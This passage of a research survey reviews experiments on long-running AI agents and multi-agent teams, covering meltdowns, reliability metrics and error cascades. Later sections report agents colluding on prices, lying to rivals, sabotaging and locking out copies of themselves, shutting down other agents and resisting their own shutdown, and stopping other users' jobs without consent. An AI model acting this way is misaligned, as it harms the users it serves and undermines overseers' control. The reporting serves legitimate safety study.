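An instruction can also disappear from the context altogether. *Governance Decay*, by Chen and colleagues, studies harnesses that summarise an agent's history to save space. A summary that keeps whatever seems relevant to the task may leave out a safety rule that has not come up yet. The agent then has no record of the rule and breaks it. A test too short to need a summary would not reveal the problem.

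### Runs that go well or derail

Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that long runs tend to end either well or in severe derailment. Their main evidence is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for what can be more than 20 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context filled up, so a larger context would probably not prevent them.

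If outcomes split in this way, an average can mislead. An agent that earns €1,000 in nine months out of ten and loses €5,000 in the tenth averages €400 a month, although it never earns that amount in any month. A company would need to know how large the losses can get and whether anyone could predict them.

According to the survey, nobody can yet predict the trigger reliably. However, Chen and colleagues cite a study of coding agents that found measurable signs of strain before a run failed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines a meltdown as a change from coherent but wrong behaviour to loops, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It proposes detecting this change by measuring how varied the agent's recent tool calls are. Such a detector would be useful even if it gave no earlier warning, because it could stop a run once a meltdown had begun.

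Other experiments fit the two-way split between success and meltdown less well. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of a set of long command-line tasks. Of the 660 runs that failed to complete the task, 518 ran out of time while the agent was still working. They were not close to finishing, with average partial-credit scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Another 19% of the failed runs ended because the agent stopped too early, often out of overconfidence. Many agents took a long series of sensible steps but did not finish, partly because of the time limit the researchers chose.

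Newer models may also derail less. *CEO-Bench* (2026) cites results for Claude Fable 5 on Vending-Bench 2, the successor to the original test. Averaged over five simulated years, the model's balance grew from $500 to about $5,700, steadily after some early fluctuations. On *CEO-Bench* itself, which simulates a company with $1 million in cash, the model's best run ended with $12.6 million after repeated large losses and recoveries. This shows that a heavy loss need not lead to collapse, but how often Claude Fable 5 collapses remains unclear, because one figure is an average and the other comes from its best run. The claim that long runs end either well or very badly therefore rests mostly on older models in one simulated business.

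### Reliability across repeated runs

An agent can also succeed at a task once and fail when it tries the same task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics for this and other aspects of reliability that an average success rate does not show. The metrics cover four dimensions that the Princeton team borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

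| Dimension | What it concerns | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with changed conditions | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
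| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

Among the predictability metrics, calibration measures whether an agent that says it is 80% sure is right 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that always says it is 80% sure and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence would not help anyone decide which invoices to check. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both.

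Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful attempts at a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each process invoices from ten suppliers, five times per supplier, and both get 80% right. The first always gets the same eight suppliers right and the other two wrong, so its score is 1. The second gets every supplier right four times out of five, so p is 0.8 and its score is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. A company could use the first agent for eight suppliers and give the other two to a clerk, but it would have to check every invoice the second agent processed.

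An agent that fails at everything gets a perfect consistency score, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. With only five attempts, an agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five tosses never split evenly and sometimes all come up the same.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for a simulated airline. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

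Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of model releases, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often could not solve it consistently. They tended to choose similar actions across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

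Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the team built the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). Two of the three robustness metrics, tool faults and data formats, make up two-ninths of the score and had little room to rise because most models were already near the maximum. The low outcome consistency of current models is more informative than the slow growth of the average, and it does not depend on how the dimensions are weighted.

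Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare severe failures. They treat it as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere cannot offset. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99, and averaging that with the other dimensions would raise its overall score.

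Recent models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the same kind of mistake as the €125,000 payment. But the test involved no real money and no real customers who could complain. A language model judged how serious each violation was, so the severity scores don't measure actual losses or how many errors an airline's staff would catch. The test is also too small to reliably detect rare violations. One that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would have only about a 12% chance of appearing in a model's 130 standard runs.

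The study's newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are already behind the best available. HORIZON's two models are older still. Later models might well be more consistent, and researchers could check by running the same tests on them.

### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

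Much of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time. The stricter score therefore mostly makes a small error rate easier to see, at least for the best models. It is still more relevant for a company that needs every answer in a batch to be right. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

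The error rates do not apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five leading models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. An agent that reads scanned invoices is therefore more exposed to errors than one that receives the amounts as text.

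Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models became significantly more reliable on these questions over the previous six months, which is more encouraging than the Princeton results. But the two tests measure different things. Kelly and colleagues used single questions so that tools and harnesses would not affect the scores. Each question starts afresh, so a model never has to work with its earlier mistakes in view.

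## Experiments on how errors pass between agents in a team

An agent in a team is exposed to other agents' mistakes as well as its own, and it often cannot tell how the other agents reached their results. It may copy a mistake, make it worse or correct it. Three recent studies measure how often each happens, and how it affects the final answer, in teams whose members share one task rather than serve different users.

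### Five designs on an equal budget

The largest study comes from Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of them with three working agents. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the harness combines their answers at the end. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work, reads the results and can ask for more over several rounds. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they settle on an answer. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers exchange some messages directly.

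The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first version of the paper covered 180 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with tasks in web research, financial analysis, office work and planning in the game Minecraft. The latest version adds software engineering and command-line tasks, for a total of 260 combinations.

Every design had the same tools, task instructions and average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, so three agents had to share what a single agent could use alone. The equal budget prevents a team from winning just because it does more thinking, but it puts teams at a disadvantage on tasks that need one long line of thought. A company that cared more about accuracy than cost might give its team a larger budget and get better results.

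| Design | Who exchanges information | Average success | Average turns | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All workers with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Workers with the orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Workers with the orchestrator and partly with one another | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

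On average, no team did much better than a single agent, and the independent teams did clearly worse. The other three designs came within 1.5 percentage points of the single agent but took roughly four to six times as many turns.

### What the error amplification factor counts

The last column of the table, the error amplification factor, is the paper's best-known result and is easy to misread. It measures how much a team's design multiplies errors relative to a single agent. The first version of the paper defined it as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and reported 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator.

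Those figures cannot be ratios of failure rates. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The latest version separates a task-level factor from a trace-level factor. The task-level factor is the ratio of failure rates, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply similar or smaller values, about 1.2 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for a team with an orchestrator. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on an analysis of the tokens in the traces. They do not count wrong answers, so 17.2 does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often.

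Even as a measure of extra work, the trace-level factor is hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages, and when the researchers sorted errors by type, they found no coordination failures in these teams. Independent teams also needed the fewest turns of the four team designs. The paper applies one value per design to all six benchmarks. These values are the same in both versions, so the two added benchmarks provide no new test of them. Adding the benchmarks did change a related result. In the first version, a high factor appeared to do more damage on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but in the latest version that effect is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.33).

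In the paper's experiments, teams that checked their work through an orchestrator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, which the researchers attribute to structured numerical results being easier to verify.

More communication came with fewer errors of some kinds but more of others. Agents under an orchestrator overlooked established information in 8% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. But agents in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated arrangements, misunderstood messages or interfered with each other in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams. Hybrid teams also accumulated more calculation errors than single agents, because rounding mistakes spread from one worker to another.

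### Work that divides and work that does not

Results varied widely by task, which the averages in the table don't show. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with an orchestrator 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the work, since one agent can study revenue, another costs and a third the competition, and the team can combine their findings at the end. Independent agents gained 57% despite their trace-level factor of 17.2.

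In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to craft an object from the materials in its inventory. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, and every team did worse. The relative drop in success rate ranged from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent teams, which succeeded 17% of the time. Each crafting step uses up materials and changes what the agent can do next, so the steps have to happen in order. According to the paper, keeping track of the inventory takes up most of the budget before the agents can communicate, and their messages use some of the rest.

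This explanation does not require mistakes to pass between agents, so the Minecraft losses are better evidence of the harm from dividing up a task than of cascades. They also show the limits of checking, since centralised teams lost 50%, more than decentralised ones. In an accounts department, three agents could split a pile of unrelated invoices, but they would probably do badly if they took turns updating one account where each entry depends on the previous balance.

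The paper's most robust statistical result is that adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. In the software and command-line benchmarks, this rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although each test had only 20 tasks and a typical uncertainty of 20 percentage points either way. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because an agent that already succeeds 60% of the time cannot improve by 81%. But if the rule holds, teams will help on fewer tasks as models improve.

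The ranking of the designs may also change with newer models. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research. Independent agents did 22% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2, but 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 6% better with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Their formula for choosing a design had picked the best one for 87% of the combinations held back from the original data, but for all three newer models it picked the hybrid design, which was never the best. All three models are now well behind the strongest available.

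### Chains in which errors fade

Passing work between agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) arranged language models in chains and asked them about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model after the first received the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three.

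They split every answer into separate claims and gave each claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less factual support. The score combines a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. They also call the ratio of the last average to the first, 0.64, an amplification factor, but it is a different measure from either of Kim's.

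Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one answer to the next.

| What the next agent did with the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened it | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept the error | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made the error worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted the claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
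| Changed it in another way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Agents corrected or weakened claims far more often than they made errors worse, and the third agent was better at this than the second. But some of the improvement came from deletion. An agent that deletes a doubtful amount from a ledger may prevent a wrong payment, but somebody still has to find out what the company owes. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the chain. A single agent that could look up documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, although its hallucination score was higher.

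The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 probably overstates the benefit of passing work on, because the model changed along with the position in the chain. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for all first answers to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the average for all third answers, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and LLaMA-3-70B third. Some of the improvement may come from LLaMA-3-70B making fewer unsupported claims.

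A separate test of model order allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it came last in a chain of three, while accuracy stayed at about 0.79. The score fell by about a fifth, compared with more than a third in the headline figure, so errors did fade but less than that figure suggests.

The study's design also includes chains of five and seven agents, and tests with false claims planted early in a chain. The paper reports no results for either, so it does not show whether errors keep fading in longer chains or return.

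The topics also make errors easier to correct. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis and can recognise a false statement about it. The payer in the invoice team has no such background knowledge to check the €125,000 in the ledger against.

### Planted errors and the team's response

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and kept everything else the same. They used three open Qwen models and six team designs, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh. Most of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

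The damage depended most on how many agents saw the error. When the researchers gave the error to every agent that received the shared task input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave it to one agent, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points. Most errors given to a single agent therefore did not change the final answer, which is consistent with *Hallucination Cascade*, where errors also faded.

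An error that reaches every agent is harder to correct because no agent has a correct version to compare it with. The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when all their members saw the same error.

The effect of an error also depended on how the agents were connected. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B model and an error in the shared input, the mesh team's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%, while that of a team with a feedback loop fell from 34% to 28%. Choosing between the two by their accuracy without the error would have favored the mesh team, which the error harmed more.

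### Predicting the whole from its parts

Yu and colleagues also tried to use measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly their team would react to an error. In their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a separate language model compares each agent's inputs and outputs across the paired runs. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant material.

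REPA then estimates how much an error in the task or in another agent's message changes each agent's input, and how much a change in that input affects the agent's output. It predicts the effect on the team by multiplying these effects along each route through the team and adding the products.

Suppose there is only one kind of error, and an error of size 1 in an invoice changes the reader's output by 0.8 (all numbers here are invented). If 0.9 of that change reaches the payer's input, and half of that reaches the payment, the predicted payment error is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.36. If the orchestrator also reads the invoice and sends the payer the amount, adding 0.10 by this second route, the total is 0.46. A more careful payer would reduce the error on both routes, but a better reader would reduce it only on the first.

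With four kinds of error, each of these numbers becomes a matrix, because a false fact in the input can lead to, say, invented content in the output. For each agent, REPA calculates

x_in = A f and x_out = M x_in

where f lists the errors in the task and in the messages from other agents, A describes how they enter the agent's input, and M describes how the agent responds. Once the researchers have estimated A and M, REPA needs only the size of the original error, the place where it enters and the order in which the agents work. It does not need to see what the agents did next.

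The researchers compared REPA's predictions with the measured effects on new questions. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.84 across the three models. Direct regression, which predicts the final error from the original one without modelling the agents in between, reached 0.47.

Some of REPA's advantage may come from an uneven comparison. The direct regression pooled cases in which all agents saw the error with cases in which only one did, while REPA had separate terms for the two. Whether all agents or only one saw the error had a large effect on accuracy, so accounting for it should also help greatly in ranking the cases. Fitting a direct regression to each group separately would show how much REPA gains from modelling the individual agents.

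REPA is also much better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Its rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. Its predictions of size were off by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. It could help a company judge which of two team designs is more sensitive to a bad invoice, but not how large the effect would be.

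The measurements depend on a language model's judgement. In a check against two stronger models, the scoring model's results matched theirs well on false facts (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on invented content (0.60). Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions rest on an earlier scoring procedure, which this check does not validate.

### Checks and team size

REPA helped to locate faults. The researchers disabled one agent's function in a team and then tried to identify that agent. Choosing the agent whose output had changed the most was right only 43% of the time, because an agent that receives bad work can look worse than the one that produced it. REPA, which accounts for what each agent inherited from others, was right 77% of the time.

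In a related test, the researchers could restore the original instructions of only one agent. Repairing the agent REPA selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of undamaged teams.

Adding agents had a less consistent effect. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models. With the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little beyond five agents, and decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size.

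These results suggest that the placement of checks matters more than the number of agents. Three workers succeeded 37% of the time when nobody compared their work, and about 46% to 48% of the time when an orchestrator or the workers themselves compared it. But an orchestrator also divides up the work and passes on information, so checking may not explain the whole difference. The large losses in Minecraft show that checking does not make up for splitting a task that one agent should do.

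To catch an error, a checker also needs information that the error has not reached. If three payers debated the €125,000 payment and all consulted the same ledger, they would probably agree to send it. None of the three studies isolates this effect. Researchers could isolate it by keeping the same workers and adding a final checker that sees the original invoice in half the runs and only the ledger in the rest.

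## Experiments with agents that meet in a shared environment

Agents can affect one another without belonging to the same team. Suppose the invoice company's sales department has its own agent, which pays refunds from the same account the payer uses to pay suppliers. Both agents may do well until the account holds too little to cover refunds and supplier payments.

Developers rarely test such encounters before releasing a model. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found only two such tests in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results. One was a set of basic tests of group capability for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run rival vending-machine businesses.

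### Searching and building together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers a wider range of encounters, all between Claude models. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, the researchers also ran independent agents and told each one where to search.

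With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Counting only flaws in those directories, the group found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The remaining difference could be due to chance, since the independent agents found only 21 flaws.

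Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws. Those 12 are a small share of the 266 the group found, but more than half of the 21 the independent agents found. The overlap was smaller with Claude Opus 4.8, whose group found 41 flaws. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the independent Opus 4.8 agents found 14, including three that the group also found.

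Agents searching for flaws barely depend on one another, since a flaw one agent misses does not spoil another's work. Agents depend on one another more when they develop software together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours and measured how many of their pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) made it into the main version.

In groups of 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate indicated fewer conflicts rather than good work.

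Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, had little effect. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the study, blames the chief executive's lack of real power, since it could not cancel work or manage a budget.

Independent work at Stanford also found that agents have trouble sharing code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes CooperBench, a study in which two agents sharing the work did worse than one agent alone.

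### Similar agents and shared resources

Agents that run on the same model and start from similar instructions often make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

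Agents that make identical demands on a shared resource can overwhelm it. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They started programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic gives no figures for the other runs, so this one may be extreme.

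A test with a single agent might have raised no concern, because asking often is a reasonable way to get a slot when no other agent is asking. The obvious remedy is for the system to limit how often each agent can ask.

Agents can also collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents buy the same product at the same wholesale price and resell it, and told each to maximise its own profit. In economic theory, this arrangement (Bertrand competition) drives prices down towards cost because each seller can win the whole market by undercutting the others. When the agents could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

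The agreement on minimum prices is plainly collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers in a fully competitive Bertrand market also end up charging the same price. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far prices stayed above wholesale, and Anthropic gives no price levels.

Training seems to influence this behaviour. Anderson reports that Claude lied to rivals and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, and that Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. If that explanation is right, training agents to resist exploitation can also make them more likely to deceive other agents and collude with them.

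However, agents do not always protect their common interest. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if nobody defects than if everybody does. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which cut everyone's rewards.

### Scattered and unreliable information

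Suppose three agents are told that a supplier is cheap and punctual, and a fourth is also told that the supplier is about to go bankrupt. The group can recognize that it should not sign a contract only if the fourth agent shares this information and the others take it into account.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on what psychologists call a hidden profile. Each group chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but combining them with the facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

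The weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because the shared facts misled them and their discussion did not correct the mistake.

A companion experiment tested how agents handle a lone dissenter who lies. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had told the agent that any source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5 did well both when it needed to trust a single source and when it needed to distrust one, so being more trusting or more suspicious alone cannot explain its success.

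### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic also gave agents instructions that they could not all carry out. It started three copies of the same model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same program, on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 runs per model and watched each run for four hours.

All the models Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents as deliberate obstacles. They interfered with one another's programs, sometimes covertly, and in many runs one agent locked the others out of the shared machine. Anthropic classifies such a lockout as a settlement by force. Its other categories are settlement by passivity, in which all but one of the agents give up, and truce, in which they all agree on a resolution.

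Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, and the LessWrong summary ranks Sonnet 5 second. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells checks on AI-written code, puts the share settled by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6. These figures fit Anthropic's description but should be treated with caution, because the post credits Anthropic with a result it had earlier attributed to the UK AI Security Institute.

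Anthropic counted some runs as truces even though Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents had first won by force, then reversed what they had done and made peace. It concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest that compared the program's performance in each language. The agent working in Rust had reasoned beforehand that Rust would probably win, and that it should avoid appearing to choose measures that favored it. The other two agents conceded and abandoned their instructions. One objection, raised in the blog post on the study, is that two of the three users lost out in an agreement they had no part in. Two users had to lose because the program could move to only one language, but the choice belonged to the people who gave the instructions. In many of the other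 truces, the agents did ask for a human to intervene.

### Whether the researchers built in the conflict

The same blog post argues that the experiment resembles a stress test. Researchers gave the agents both contradictory instructions and the administrator rights that made lockouts possible, a combination that is rare in ordinary use. The closest Anthropic comes to a reply is a single clause saying that behaviour it had observed in real deployment inspired the experiment. It doesn't describe that behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell how serious it was.

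Conflict between agents can also arise without a researcher planning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 acknowledges that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve goals that users assign. A passage from it quoted on the forum Hacker News describes agents that were solving mathematics problems when a harness fault put some of them in the same working directory, with shared files and usage limits. Many of these agents shut down others that shared their resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic had observed this only once, and it does not say whether this case inspired the later experiment.

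The objection is right about frequency. The number of fights depends on how often agents receive incompatible instructions and how often they then use force, and the experiment measures only the second. If agents with such instructions use force 60% of the time, a company can expect six fights in 100,000 tasks when one task in 10,000 brings agents into conflict, and 600 when one in 100 does. Nobody has published how often tasks bring agents into conflict, so there is no basis for choosing between these estimates.

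But the researchers built in only the conflict. The agents did not have to resort to sabotage and could have stopped and asked for help, as some eventually did. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of how these models respond to conflict, at least when they have administrator rights and their rivals are copies of themselves.

### One agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a milder kind of conflict in *Worse Together*. The agents' users want different things from a shared resource that cannot satisfy everyone, but sensible compromises exist. Each agent serves its own user and nobody sets a common goal, whereas Kim and colleagues gave every team a single task when they measured error amplification.

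The researchers built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments. They compared teams with one agent per user against a single coordinator agent that served everyone, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. They used two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, but did not test every model in every environment. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

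| Environment | What users share | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | An overnight token allowance | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% | A lead that ranks jobs by value |
| Merge queue | Test machines before a software release | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% | A stated order of priority |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% | Stricter booking instructions |
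| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate | Making agents read messages before checkout |

The percentages measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. The first two rows give the value of completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one. In the personal-assistant environment, success meant honouring one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

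In the computing environment, 4 to 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs to run overnight. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the allowance was 100 million, so some had to wait. The share of agents that did anything was smaller in larger teams. For Sonnet 5, it fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, or fewer than two agents per team. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline.

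The OpenAI and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run depending on the model. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a company that looked only at total output might prefer agents that override its own staff. A Claude model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. This weakens the comparison, which favours Claude.

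Agents in the clinic experiment often failed for reasons other than a shortage of information. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and an agent could fit them in only by moving a routine appointment. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over two to five calls instead of one. With all five models, teams did worse than the coordinator in these scenarios, by 8 to 36 percentage points. Yet in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. The Opus 5 agents most often booked the patient on a later day.

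Messaging did not always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that had only shared patient notes and the calendar succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams that could also message each other. In the computing environment, where agents had no such notes, teams without messaging achieved only 7% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

In the personal-assistant environment, many failures came from timing. Depending on the model, the special request was sent to the ordering agent in 94% to 99% of runs but reached its context before checkout in only 47% to 67%. The order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message reached the agent's context before checkout, compared with 19% to 36% when it did not. In the invoice company, the payer might send the money while a message telling it to wait was still unread. These failures were partly due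 to the harness, and another harness might deliver messages sooner.

### Which remedies worked where

In the computing environment, the researchers added a lead with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the results, including one that could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not. The success of advisory leads suggests that lack of power was not the only reason the chief executive failed in Anthropic's game experiment. An overnight budget also has a clear measure of success, which a fantasy game lacks.

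In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did well without a lead once they knew the release manager's priorities. Sonnet 5 agents did too when the researchers also told them to drop the last item.

Giving a lead sole control of checkout did not help in the personal-assistant environment either. When the researchers reran failed runs with Opus 5, the agents honoured the request 45.5% of the time without a lead and 47.4% with one. The main problem was unread messages, and blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. With Sonnet 5, the block raised it from 30.3% to 62.3%.

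In the clinic, three instructions raised the success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. They told agents to give every urgent patient a same-day appointment, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before the call ended. Both rates were higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator seems to have worked without these instructions, which might have helped it too.

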